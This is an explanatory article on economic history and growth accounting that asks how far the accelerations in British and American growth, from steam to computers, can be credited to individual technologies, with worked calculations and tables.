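# Can historical growth accelerations be credited to individual technologies?

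## What would it mean to credit a growth acceleration to one technology?

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. For most of history it was too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime. It then sped up, first in Britain from the late 18th century, and historians and economists have often linked each acceleration to a new technology, such as the steam engine, electric power or the computer. Since the 1950s economists have tried to measure these links by dividing growth into parts and attributing each part to a cause.

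A growth acceleration is a lasting rise in the growth rate. It differs from a high level of output, which a rich country can have while growing slowly, and from a single good year, which may only be a recovery from a bad one.

Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence alone to bring explosive growth, meaning growth of world output by tens of percent a year, about ten times the modern rate. This forecast credits a future acceleration to one technology. How far the past counts as evidence for or against it depends partly on whether earlier accelerations can be credited to single technologies, and in what sense.

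### The terms

Most of the measurements are of labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) divides an index of output by an index of the hours worked by employees, the self-employed and unpaid family workers.

Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment. A labourer with a mechanical digger moves more earth than one with a shovel. Economists call this capital deepening, meaning growth in capital per worker. Output per hour can also rise because workers become better educated or more experienced, which is an improvement in labour quality. And it can rise because an economy gets more out of the same workers and equipment. This is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of all measured inputs.

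Economists infer TFP growth by subtracting the growth of labour and capital from the growth of output, so it includes everything the measured inputs miss. Crafts and Woltjer (2021) point out in *Growth accounting in economic history* that this covers not only new technology but also better allocation of workers and machines, gains from larger scale, and measurement error.

*Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) treats much of capital deepening as a result of TFP growth. When manufacturers become more efficient at making machines, machines get cheaper and other firms buy more of them. A better way of making computers therefore appears in the statistics twice, as TFP growth in the computer industry and as capital deepening in the firms that buy computers.

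Economists call steam, electricity and ICT (information and communications technology, meaning computers, software and telecommunications equipment) general-purpose technologies. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) adopts a definition in which such a technology has much room for improvement at first, comes to be widely used for many purposes, and has many complementarities with other technologies. Two technologies are complementary when together they raise output by more than the sum of what each adds alone. Credit is hard to divide between them because the extra output belongs to neither technology by itself.

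A growth acceleration that looks small as an annual rate has a large effect over time because growth compounds. An economy that grows by 1 percent a year doubles in about 70 years. At 2 percent it doubles in 35 years, and at 30 percent in less than three. Over a century, 1 percent annual growth multiplies output by 2.7, and 2 percent growth multiplies it by 7.2.

Britain offers a real case. Crafts (2020) estimates in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that output per worker grew by 0.31 percent a year between 1800 and 1830 and by 0.92 percent a year between 1830 and 1860, a difference of only about 0.6 percentage points. On an index that starts at 100 in 1770, output per worker rose from about 125 in 1830 to 164 in 1860. At the old rate it would have reached only about 137.

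### The accelerations and their sizes

Four accelerations dominate the debate. Two took place in the United States, and the economist Daniel Sichel has compared growth rates before, during and after the later one. The economist Basil Halperin plotted how long world output took to double at each point over the past million years in his November 2026 essay *Macrohistory in Six Facts*.

| Acceleration | Measure | Before | After | Source |
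|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Industrial Revolution | Output per worker | 0.31% a year (1800–30) | 0.92% a year (1830–60) | Crafts |
| United States, 1920s | Output per hour | 1.90% a year (1909–19) | 2.37% a year (1919–29) | Crafts and Woltjer |
| United States, 1995–2004 | Output per hour | 1.6% a year (1974–95) | 3.2% a year (1995–2004) | Sichel |
| World, long run | Total output | Doubling every 100,000 years | Doubling about every 35 years | Halperin |

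The British acceleration looked much sharper in older estimates, which go back to 1962 work by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole. These put British output growth at 2.7 percent a year between 1800 and 1830. Revisions in the 1980s and early 1990s lowered the figure to 1.9 percent, and the most recent estimates that Crafts and Woltjer report lower it to 1.6 percent. The early work had used an unsuitable price index and given the fast-growing cotton industry far too much weight. The estimate of labour productivity growth fell proportionally even more. Deane and Cole put it at 1.3 percent a year for the same period, about four times the current figure.

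Estimates of the timing have changed too. Crafts estimates that output per worker grew by 0.43 percent a year from 1770 to 1800, slightly faster than from 1800 to 1830, which would mean that labour productivity did not accelerate until after 1830. Crafts and Woltjer, whose estimates start in 1760, find a slight rise instead, from 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point in data this old is weak evidence either way.

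Evidence for earlier periods is even less certain. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) reconstructed English TFP from 1250 to 1870 using mainly wages and population. They reason that if land and technology are fixed, wages fall as population grows and rise as it shrinks. English wages and population followed this pattern from 1300 to 1630, as plagues cut the population and it then recovered. In the 17th century, wages rose above what the earlier pattern implied for a population of that size, which they interpret as productivity growth. They find no productivity growth before 1600, about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. If they are right, the Industrial Revolution sped up productivity growth that had begun two centuries earlier.

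Gregory Clark used wages, rents and returns to capital to estimate that English productivity was no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. Their result also depends on how they treat land. Steam power made land less important in production, because energy no longer had to come from the land, and they allow for that change. Without the allowance, they estimate a much larger break in productivity in 1810. This choice affects how much productivity growth can be credited to steam, because they count one of steam's effects as a change in the role of land rather than as a change in productivity.

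American data for the 20th century are firmer, but the size of the 1920s acceleration depends on the measure. Growth in output per hour rose by about half a percentage point from the 1910s to the 1920s. TFP growth rose by about one point, from 0.64 to 1.63 percent a year, while the contributions of capital deepening and labour quality both fell. In estimates presented by Crafts and Woltjer, growth in output per hour kept rising after the 1920s, reaching 3.3 percent a year in 1960–73 before dropping to 1.5 percent. Baily and colleagues, following the economist Robert Gordon, date the American turning point to about 1870 and treat the next hundred years, including the 1920s, as a single era of fast growth.

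The acceleration of 1995 lasted nine years, barely long enough to count as lasting. Growth then fell back to 1.7 percent a year, but output per hour in 2004 was still about 15 percent higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. People had trouble seeing the acceleration at the time. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy is in a period of high growth. With data up to 2025, the model clearly identifies the mid-1990s to the early 2000s as such a period. When the data end in 1997, the estimated probability is rising, but a high-growth period is still far from certain.

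Statisticians have also revised the official figures for the years just before the acceleration. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) reports that, in September 1996, the official estimate of labour productivity growth between 1989 and 1995 was 0.89 percent a year. By February 2000, after statisticians had begun to count software as investment and made other changes, the estimate for the same years was 1.40 percent, and in June 2026 it was 1.51. An acceleration is the difference between two growth rates, so raising the earlier rate by six-tenths of a point substantially reduces the measured acceleration unless the later rate rises too.

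World output has clearly grown faster over time, but the numbers are rough. Halperin concedes that measuring output a million years ago is hard. The modern figure is also imprecise. A doubling time of 35 years corresponds to growth of 2 percent a year, but at the 3.0 percent that the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projects for 2026, world output would double in about 23 years.

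Halperin also points out that US GDP per person has grown at a steady 2 percent or so a year for 150 years. Growth stayed on that trend as electricity, cars and computers arrived. The American accelerations of the 1920s and 1990s are visible in output per hour when economists compare decades, but they nearly disappear in GDP per person over the full 150 years.

### Three meanings of credit

Suppose that growth did accelerate while a new technology was spreading. A claim that the technology deserves the credit can still mean several things.

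Crediting a growth acceleration to one technology may mean calculating the share of total growth that the technology accounts for. An economist takes the growth that came from firms' use of the new equipment and from rising efficiency in the industry that made it, weights each by its size in the economy, adds them, and compares the sum with total growth.

Credit may instead mean how much the economy would have lost if the technology had never existed. Measuring that loss requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the technology. Crafts warns that growth accounting does not answer this "much harder" question. Without computers, firms would have put some of the money into other equipment, but some of the other investment that computers encouraged would not have taken place. The loss depends on the balance between these effects, and no statistical office records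 either. Where a good substitute exists, the loss can be smaller than the share of growth that growth accounting assigns to the technology. Water power, for instance, remained a cost-effective alternative to steam in many British activities for decades after James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769.

Or it may mean that the technology was a trigger, without which other inventions would have come much later or not at all. The technology then also gets credit for everything those inventions added, with no natural end date.

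In 1830, the steam engine had a low accounting share but was a strong candidate for a trigger of later growth. Six decades after Watt's patent, steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock, so they could have contributed only a tiny share of growth up to then. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway also opened in 1830. The early railways depended wholly on steam engines, and by 1855 the capital in British railways equaled 30 percent of GDP.

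This sort of claim needs evidence that each later invention did stem from the technology, though. Steam came to drive the machinery in cotton mills, but according to the historian G. N. von Tunzelmann, whose work Crafts cites, inventors had originally developed all the major advances in textile production for other forms of power.

### A share of growth and a share of the acceleration

Even in the accounting sense, credit can mean a technology's share of growth or its share of the acceleration, and the two are easily confused. If labour productivity growth rises from 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year and a technology contributes 0.6 points of the later rate, its share of growth is 24 percent, regardless of what it contributed before. Its share of the acceleration depends on that earlier contribution. If it contributed nothing before, it accounts for 0.6 points of the one-point rise, or 60 percent.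 If it already contributed 0.5 points, it accounts for only 0.1 points, or 10 percent.

Whether a technology caused an acceleration depends on how much it contributed to the change in growth, but most studies report its share of growth. That share can be large even when growth has slowed. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, credit information technology with more than a third of American labour productivity growth from 2004 to 2012, a period of slower growth than the years before it.

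A source's share of an acceleration can also exceed 100 percent. In the 1920s, TFP growth made up 69 percent of American growth in output per hour. But TFP growth had risen since the previous decade by more than twice as much as growth in output per hour, so its share of the acceleration was over 200 percent, while the combined contribution of the other sources fell. The arithmetic is correct, but such a percentage can't be read as part of a whole.

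Some economists have divided an acceleration among its sources. A San Francisco Fed table, based on work by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, does this for a rise of 1.04 percentage points in American labour productivity growth between 1991–95 and 1996–99. Sichel found that growth was 1.6 points faster in 1995–2004 than in the two decades before. It was only one point faster than the average since 1947, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts at 2.2 percent a year. Economists have to choose which years to compare before they can say how much of the acceleration a technology explains, and the choice changes both the total and the technology's part in it.

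## How does growth accounting measure one technology's contribution?

Growth accounting splits the growth of output into the contributions of capital, labour and TFP. Economists had calculated this split before 1957, when Robert Solow derived it from a production function, an equation that relates output to inputs. With a few more terms, growth accounting can also estimate the contribution of a single technology.

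### From a production function to the Solow residual

The version most common in economic history is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = A × Kᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ

Y is output, K is the capital stock, L is labour and A is TFP. The exponent α (alpha) is the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1 percent. Historians usually set it between 0.25 and 0.40. If it is 0.35, then 10 percent more capital yields about 3.4 percent more output, while 10 percent more of both inputs yields 10 percent more output. A 10 percent rise in A also yields 10 percent more output, with no extra inputs.

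Nobody can observe A directly. Economists find its growth rate by subtraction:

g(A) = g(Y) − sₖ × g(K) − sₗ × g(L)

Here g( ) is the annual growth rate of the quantity in brackets, and sₖ and sₗ are the shares of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. The Solow residual is what remains after the subtraction. The income shares replace the exponents on the assumption that markets are competitive. If firms buy more of each input until the last unit adds no more than it costs, each input is paid what its last unit adds, and capital's share of income equals α.

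Crafts and Woltjer give figures for Britain between 1830 and 1860, with land as a third input. Capital grew by 2.9 percent a year and had a weight of 0.35, so it contributed 1.02 percentage points. Labour contributed 0.55 points and land 0.02. Output grew by 2.3 percent, which leaves 0.71 points for TFP. Any error in output growth changes the TFP estimate by the same amount. For example, downward revisions to British output growth in 1800–30 cut the estimate of TFP growth from 1.45 to 0.37 percent a year.

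Subtracting the growth of labour from both sides gives the equation for labour productivity:

g(Y/L) = sₖ × g(K/L) + g(A)

Growth accounting splits growth in labour productivity into capital deepening, which is growth in capital per worker, and a residual. Using this approach, Solow attributed seven-eighths of the rise in American labour productivity between 1909 and 1949 to technological change. That figure combines every technology with everything else in the residual, so it doesn't separate the contribution of electricity from that of better management.

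### Separating out one technology

Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, split both terms. They separated computer hardware, software and communication equipment from other capital, and they separated TFP growth in making computers and computer chips from TFP growth in other industries. Crafts adapted their equation to steam. With simpler symbols, it is:

g(Y/L) = sₙ × g(Kₙ/L) + sₒ × g(Kₒ/L) + γ × g(Aₙ) + φ × g(Aₒ)

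The subscript n stands for the new technology and o for everything else. Kₙ is the capital that embodies the technology, such as all the computers firms use, and sₙ is the share of national income that this capital earns. Kₒ and sₒ are the equivalents for other capital. Aₙ is TFP in the industry that makes the new equipment, and γ (gamma) is that industry's share of total output. Aₒ is TFP in the rest of the economy, and φ (phi) is the rest of the economy's share of total output. Oliner and Sichel also include a term for labour quality, which Crafts folds into TFP growth in the rest of the economy.

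Growth accounting credits the technology with the gain from using more of the equipment, sₙ × g(Kₙ/L), and the gain from making that equipment more efficiently, γ × g(Aₙ), where sₙ and γ are shares and g denotes a growth rate.

Firms' accounts don't list what their computers earned, so the income share has to be calculated. Oliner and Sichel assume that firms earn the same net return on every type of capital, since otherwise they would move their money to the better investment. In 1997 that return was about 4 percent. A personal computer also lost about 30 percent of its value to depreciation and another 34 percent because computer prices were falling, so it had to earn 68 percent of its value in a year to be worth buying. Multiplying such a rate by the value of all computers in use and dividing by total income gives computers' share of income.

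In the first half of the 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year, but hardware earned only 1.4 percent of income, so it contributed about a quarter of a percentage point to growth. To contribute a whole point with that share, the stock would have had to grow by about 70 percent a year. A new technology makes up little of the economy's capital, so its contribution will look small in growth accounting however good it is. Better quality can raise the measured growth of its stock, but that growth is still multiplied by a small share of income.

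The share also depends on definitions. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh counted the services of owner-occupied houses and consumer durables as output. Partly for that reason, they put the income share of business computers at 1.12 percent in 1996–98, compared with Oliner and Sichel's 1.65 percent. The assumption that firms already hold the right amount of each kind of capital matters even more. Michael Kiley dropped it, allowed for the disruption of installing new computers, and estimated that computers had reduced growth since the mid-1970s. Oliner and Sichel reply that his estimate overstates the start-up costs, because even mature computer systems need a great deal of support.

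### Hulten's theorem

Growth accounting weights an industry's TFP growth by its output because of a result known as Hulten's theorem. Hulten (1978) proved that an economy's TFP growth is a weighted sum of TFP growth in its industries, as Evsey Domar had proposed in 1961. Each industry's weight, called its Domar weight, is its sales divided by GDP. A small productivity gain in one activity therefore raises total output by the gain times that activity's sales as a share of GDP. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for a fifth of spending becomes 10 percent less productive, so total output falls by 2 percent.

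Sales include what firms sell to one another, so the weights add up to more than one. Oliner and Sichel's treatment of computer chips shows why they should. Consumers buy few chips directly, but total output still rises when chip makers become more efficient. Chip makers can either make the same number of chips with fewer workers, who then produce something else, or supply more chips to other industries.

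Nothing about the supply chain matters beyond the direct saving, because in a competitive economy every buyer values the last unit of a good at its price. Moving a worker or a machine from one use to another therefore makes no difference to the value of output.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, explain that Hulten's theorem requires an efficient economy, a fixed supply of labour and other basic inputs, and a small change in productivity. For large changes, the theorem is exact only if sales shares stay constant, as they do when all production functions are Cobb–Douglas. Walmart and American electricity producers both have sales of roughly 4 percent of GDP, so by Hulten's theorem the same loss of productivity in either should do equal damage. This is wrong for a large loss, because other shops can replace Walmart much more easily than anything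 can replace electricity.

As oil became scarce in the 1970s, its sales rose from 2 percent of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks reduced world output by 0.61 percent, where the theorem with a fixed share would give 0.23 percent. Complementarity between inputs makes large losses bigger, and large gains smaller, than the initial share suggests.

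Imperfect competition causes other problems. When firms have market power, prices exceed costs and sales no longer measure what an extra unit is worth. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) presents a model with imperfect information and indebted firms, in which a sector with small sales can have a large effect on the economy. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) reports that when Belgian manufacturers gained 1 percent more suppliers, their unit costs fell by around 0.3 percent. This effect should be zero if the theorem's assumptions hold. Gains and losses of suppliers could account for around half of Belgian productivity growth between 2002 and 2018. A technology that creates many new firms may therefore add more than its sales share implies.

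### Falling prices and the social saving

To measure TFP growth in making steam power or computers, an economist would ideally have records of all the inputs and outputs of the industry. Prices are easier to find, and under the same assumptions they contain the same information:

g(A) = sₖ × g(r) + sₗ × g(w) − g(p)

Here r is the return on capital, w is the wage and p is the price of the industry's product. If the price falls by 2 percent while wages and returns stay the same, the industry pays the same for each worker and machine but receives 2 percent less for each unit it sells. It can cover its costs only if it produces about 2 percent more with the same inputs, and that increase is TFP growth.

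The inference fails if prices fall for some other reason, such as weak demand. Oliner and Sichel considered this possibility for chips, whose prices fell sharply after 1995. Weak demand should have reduced profits, but the profit margin of Intel, the largest chip maker, rose from an average of 20 percent in 1990–95 to 25 percent in 1996–99. They called this evidence "far from definitive" because it came from one company.

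Economic historians had been using price falls in a different way since the early 1960s, when Robert Fogel introduced the social saving to study American railways. The social saving is the extra cost of producing the same output with the next-best older technology. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, gives a simple example. If a million people pay $8 for something that would have cost them $10 without an invention, the social saving is $2 million. In symbols:

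social saving = (p₀ − p₁) × q₁

where p₀ is the price with the old technology, p₁ is the price with the new one and q₁ is the quantity that people buy at the new price.

Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of the Contribution of a New Technology*, showed how the social saving relates to growth accounting. Dividing the social saving by the industry's sales, p₁ × q₁, gives p₀/p₁ − 1. If input prices are constant, this equals the proportional rise in TFP. The social saving as a share of GDP is therefore the rise in TFP multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. Both methods give the same answer for the gain from making the technology more efficiently.

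The social saving usually overstates the benefit, because people buy more of a good when it gets cheaper. Someone who makes ten railway journeys a year might have made only two by stagecoach, and would not have paid the coach fare for the other eight. The error is largest for inventions that cut prices most. Leunig calculates it for the case in which each 1 percent rise in price reduces purchases by about 1 percent. If the price falls by 10 percent, the true gain is 95 percent of the social saving. If the price halves, it is 69 percent, and if the price falls to a tenth of its old level, it is only 26 percent.

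### A worked example: steam power from 1870 to 1910

Crafts used the social saving to estimate TFP growth in British steam power, with the steam engine of 1870 as the older technology. The annual cost of one horsepower, including coal, labour, interest and depreciation, fell from £8.0 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910. In 1900 prices, it fell from £7.9 to £4.0, which is equivalent to TFP growth of 1.7 percent a year. For the quantity of steam power, Crafts used the 9.659 million horsepower recorded in 1907.

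| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per horsepower | £7.9 − £4.0 | £3.9 a year |
| Social saving | £3.9 × 9.659 million | £37.67 million |
| Share of GDP | £37.67 million ÷ GDP | 1.84% |
| Contribution of TFP growth | 1.84% ÷ 40 years | 0.05 points a year |
| Contribution of capital deepening | 2.2% income share × 3.9% annual growth in horsepower per worker | 0.09 points a year |
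| Total | 0.05 + 0.09 | 0.14 points a year |

The result agrees with the formula that links the social saving to TFP. The cost per horsepower in 1870 was almost twice that in 1910, so TFP had risen by about 98 percent. The total cost of steam power in 1910 was £4.0 per horsepower × 9.659 million horsepower, or about 1.9 percent of GDP. 98 percent of that is again about 1.84 percent of GDP.

The inputs are rough. The costs are for a textile mill in Lancashire, where coal was cheap, and other users may have saved more or less. The estimate also depends on the quantity of steam power assumed. Only about 1.7 million steam horsepower were in use in 1870, and at that quantity the saving would have been about £6.5 million, roughly a sixth of Crafts's figure. If demand responded to price as in Leunig's example, the true gain would be about 1.3 percent of GDP, or 0.03 points a year. These corrections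 are large relative to the estimate, but they change annual growth by only hundredths of a percentage point. They also exclude the railways, which Crafts treats separately.

### Quality, new goods and spillovers

Comparing computer prices over time requires adjusting for quality. A computer that costs as much as last year's but runs twice as fast is cheaper for the computing power it provides. Statisticians make this adjustment with hedonic price indexes, which estimate what buyers pay for features such as speed and memory and lower the measured price when those features improve. A new computer that is twice as powerful as an old one then counts as two old ones. The adjustment raises the measured growth of both the computer stock and TFP in making computers.

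No such indexes exist for steam engines or early electrical equipment, so comparisons between these technologies and computers are biased in favour of computers. Horsepower counts capture some of the improvement in steam engines, and annual costs reflect their lower use of coal, but neither captures a smoother flow of power. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, estimated the size of the bias by comparing the United States with Britain, where statisticians still measured computer prices in the traditional way. In 1989–94 official computer prices fell 8.8 percentage points a year faster in the United States than in Britain. Crafts concluded that hedonic prices added a little under 0.1 points a year to the capital-deepening contribution of ICT and about as much to its TFP contribution. Together these add nearly 0.2 points, more than the whole contribution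 of stationary steam engines in the worked example.

Some technologies also provide things that people could not buy before at any price. Railway passengers, for example, often paid more than they would have for the older form of transport because the train was faster. Comparing fares alone would make the social saving on those journeys negative, so historians who estimate it for passengers have to put a value on travel time. Growth accounting also misses much of the benefit of faster travel, and GDP does not include leisure time.

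Spillovers raise a different problem, because the accounts include the output they add but don't credit it to the technology. If other firms learn to organise their work better from one firm's use of the new equipment, the price of the equipment doesn't include the value of what they learn. If each 1 percent of extra capital in the new technology raises output elsewhere by β (beta) percent in this way, the residual contains an extra β × g(Kₙ), which the extended equation counts as TFP growth in the rest of the economy.

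Crafts and Woltjer note that economists have no generally agreed method for measuring spillovers. Finding them would move credit between industries but leave total TFP growth the same. In transport, simulations by Anthony Venables and Michael Gasiorek suggest that the total benefit may be as much as 50 percent above the usual estimate when cheaper transport lets firms cluster together and produce on a larger scale. This is an upper figure from a model and may not apply to steam or computing.

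### Gross and net contributions

Growth accounting credits a technology with all the income from the capital that embodies it. But the firms that bought steam engines could have bought something else. In the 2001 paper, Crafts describes the results as gross contributions. Reading them as net contributions requires assuming that the new equipment displaced no investment in older kinds of capital. Leunig likewise argues that the method implicitly assumes that the resources that went into the technology would otherwise have been idle.

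The social saving makes the opposite assumption, that railway investors who earned only a normal return could have earned the same elsewhere. It therefore counts only the fall in costs as a gain to the economy, and not the return on railway capital. For steam engines in 1870–1910, this method would reduce the contribution from 0.14 percentage points a year to 0.05.

The two methods also differ when a country exports most of what a new industry makes, because falling prices pass much of the benefit to foreign buyers. Crafts compares figures for Ireland. In growth accounting, ICT contributed 3.82 percentage points a year to Irish growth in 1995–2000, mostly through TFP growth in making equipment. The social saving, which counts the benefit to Irish users, was 0.39 points a year in 1992–99.

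A gross contribution also does not answer the counterfactual question, which Crafts words as "how much faster was productivity growth as a result of ICT". Answering it would require modeling how fast other capital would have grown without ICT.

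## How much did steam add to British growth?

Britain used steam engines for more than a century before they noticeably raised its growth rate. Thomas Newcomen built the first widely used engine in 1712, mainly for mines, and James Watt patented a more efficient design in 1769. Crafts estimates that until 1830 steam added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Steam's contribution was greatest between 1850 and 1870, at about 0.4 points a year.

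### The spread of steam power

In Newcomen's engine, cold water condensed the steam in a cylinder, leaving a partial vacuum, and outside air pressure drove the piston down. Each stroke wasted fuel because the cylinder had to warm up again. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. Later engineers raised the steam pressure, which got more work from each pound of coal but needed stronger boilers. According to Crafts, an engine burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour before Watt and 12.5 pounds with Watt's design. High pressure reduced this to 5 pounds in the mid-19th century and 2 in the early 20th.

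Arthur Woolf pioneered high-pressure engines in the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was very expensive. Lancashire's textile mills had cheap coal and kept using low-pressure engines until the early 1840s, when a better boiler became available. In a typical mill, one horsepower cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost then fell to £13.4 in 1850, £8.0 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Jeremy Atack found a similar fall of just over 80 percent in the United States between the 1820s and the 1890s, so the fall was probably not unique to Lancashire.

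The historian John Kanefsky compiled the horsepower figures that Crafts uses. They cover stationary engines, not locomotives or ships.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Wind (horsepower) | Steam's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 20,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
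| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | 98% |

Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830. At £20.4 per horsepower, steam power cost its users about £3.4 million that year, or roughly 1 percent of GDP. With spending that low, cheaper steam could not add much to national output unless it also caused improvements elsewhere.

A few industries used most of the steam engines. *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (Edquist and Henrekson, 2006) reports that Britain's mines and factories had about 2,200 engines in 1800, almost half of them in mining. In 1870, mining, textiles and metal manufacture still used 88 percent of industrial steam power. Farming and services, apart from transport, used hardly any.

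### Steam's contribution to labour productivity

Crafts applied the accounting equation for a single technology to steam, adding the gain from using more steam equipment to the gain from that equipment's rising efficiency. The 2003 version of his paper covered stationary engines and railways, and the 2004 version added steamships.

| Percentage points a year | 1760–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
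|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary engines | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Railways | – | – | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Engines and railways | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Steamships | – | – | – | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| All steam | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Railways account for most of the increase after 1830. Railway capital per worker grew by 22.8 percent a year between 1830 and 1850, but railway profits were only 0.6 percent of GDP, so it added just 0.14 percentage points a year. Over the next two decades, railway efficiency rose by 3.5 percent a year. Railway output had reached 4 percent of GDP, so the efficiency gains alone added 0.14 points a year. After 1870, railway investment slowed and the railways' contribution fell to 0.07 points.

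Steamships came later because early ones had to carry so much coal that they had little room for cargo. In 1870 the longest profitable steam voyage was about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s more efficient engines had made it worthwhile to steam from Britain to the Far East.

The estimate for 1800–30 depends partly on Crafts's assumption that the efficiency of steam power didn't change in Lancashire. The price of steam power in Manchester stayed the same while prices in general were falling, which would normally mean that steam power was becoming less efficient, but Crafts thought this unlikely. He counted only the improvements in Cornwall, which were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year by the early 1830s. In the 2003 version, he considered changes in efficiency ranging from a fall of 0.6 percent a year to a rise of 1.2 percent, and concluded that no value in that range would change his main results.

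G. N. von Tunzelmann had reached a similar conclusion in 1978 by estimating how much Watt's engines saved their users in 1800 compared with Newcomen's. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, summarises the result: without Watt's invention, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower, equivalent to about three months' growth in output per worker at the rate of the time. This estimate assumes that users would otherwise have kept Newcomen's engine, so it measures the value of Watt's improvement rather than what Britain would have lost with no steam engines at all.

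### Steam's share of the acceleration

Crafts concludes that steam could not have been the main source of British growth in the 19th century: "At no time is its impact large enough to dominate." He does not calculate how much of the acceleration steam explains, but his tables contain the figures needed to do so.

His growth accounts give GDP growth and labour's contribution to it, which is the growth of the labour force multiplied by 0.6. In 1780–1831 GDP grew by 1.7 percent a year and labour contributed 0.80 points, so the labour force grew by 1.33 percent a year (0.80 ÷ 0.6) and output per worker by about 0.37 percent. The same calculation for 1831–73 gives growth in output per worker of 1.15 percent a year, about 0.78 points higher than in the earlier period.

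Engines and railways contributed between 0.01 and 0.02 points a year before 1830 and an average of 0.29 points from 1830 to 1870. Their contribution therefore rose by about 0.27 points, roughly a third of the acceleration. This share is calculated from Crafts's tables and is not a result he published. The periods also don't match exactly, because the growth accounts divide at 1780, 1831 and 1873 and the steam estimates at 1800, 1830, 1850 and 1870.

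Other reasonable choices change the answer:

| Calculation | Rise in growth of output per worker | Rise in steam's contribution | Steam's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines and railways | 0.78 points | 0.27 points | 35% |
| With steamships | 0.78 points | 0.29 points | 37% |
| With steamships and Crafts's 2020 growth estimates, 1800–30 to 1830–60 | 0.61 points | 0.25 points | 41% |
| Engines and railways, efficiency gains only | 0.78 points | 0.12 points | 15% |

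The last row counts only the fall in costs, as the social saving does, and this more than halves steam's share. Most of the uncertainty about how much steam contributed to the acceleration therefore comes from the choice between a gross and a net measure, not from the historical data.

Steam contributed a smaller share of British growth than of the acceleration in that growth. Steam engines and railways accounted for about 4 percent of growth in output per worker in 1780–1831 and about 25 percent in 1831–73.

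Crafts estimates that the growing use of steam engines added 0.18 percentage points a year to growth in industrial output per worker in 1830–70 and 0.39 points in 1870–1910. Over roughly the same periods, that growth slowed from 1.5 to 0.8 percent a year, so steam's share of it rose from an eighth to about half. The 2003 version of these estimates put the contributions at only 0.11 and 0.20 points, so the exact shares are doubtful, but they rise in both versions. Crafts uses these figures to reject the idea that British industry slowed after 1870 because the gains from steam were exhausted.

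Other technologies could account for much of the remaining two-thirds. In the 2002 paper, Crafts counts both TFP growth and investment in new kinds of equipment as technological change, and finds that together they explain the whole acceleration in labour productivity. Some of the industries that improved fastest were not heavy users of steam at first. Knick Harley put TFP growth between 1780 and 1860 at 1.9 percent a year in cotton, 1.3 percent in worsted cloth, 1.3 percent in canals and railways, and 0.9 percent in iron. Deirdre McCloskey's earlier estimates were higher for both textile industries, at 2.6 percent for cotton and 1.8 percent for worsted.

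### Doubts about the growth estimates

All these shares depend on estimates of British growth that some historians reject. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued in 1992 that the estimates miss much of the progress made before 1830. Economists had to guess how fast output grew in many services and smaller trades, could not measure improvements in quality, and had few records from small firms. Peter Temin added in 1997 that Britain exported a wide range of manufactured goods, which would be surprising if only cotton and iron had become more productive. Crafts and Harley replied with a model of trade in which a fast-growing population and limited farmland led Britain to export many kinds of manufactures anyway.

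If the critics are right, steam's share of the acceleration is larger but its share of early growth is smaller. Suppose output per worker grew by 0.7 percent a year in 1780–1831, instead of 0.4 percent. The later acceleration would then be only 0.45 points, and steam's 0.27 points would be 60 percent of it. But steam's share of growth before 1831 would drop from 4 percent to about 2 percent. Widespread early progress would also be hard to credit to steam, because so few trades used it then.

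Early growth may also have been a greater achievement than it looks. In his 2020 paper, Crafts points out that population growth rose from 0.36 percent a year in 1700–70 to 1.13 percent in 1770–1820. Before industrialisation, population growth above about 0.5 percent a year pushed wages down. Had that pattern held, the faster population growth would have cut real wages by about 25 percent by 1820, but they rose by about 12 percent. Steam can explain very little of this difference, since it added less than 1 percent to output per worker between 1770 and 1820.

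### The case that coal and steam were essential

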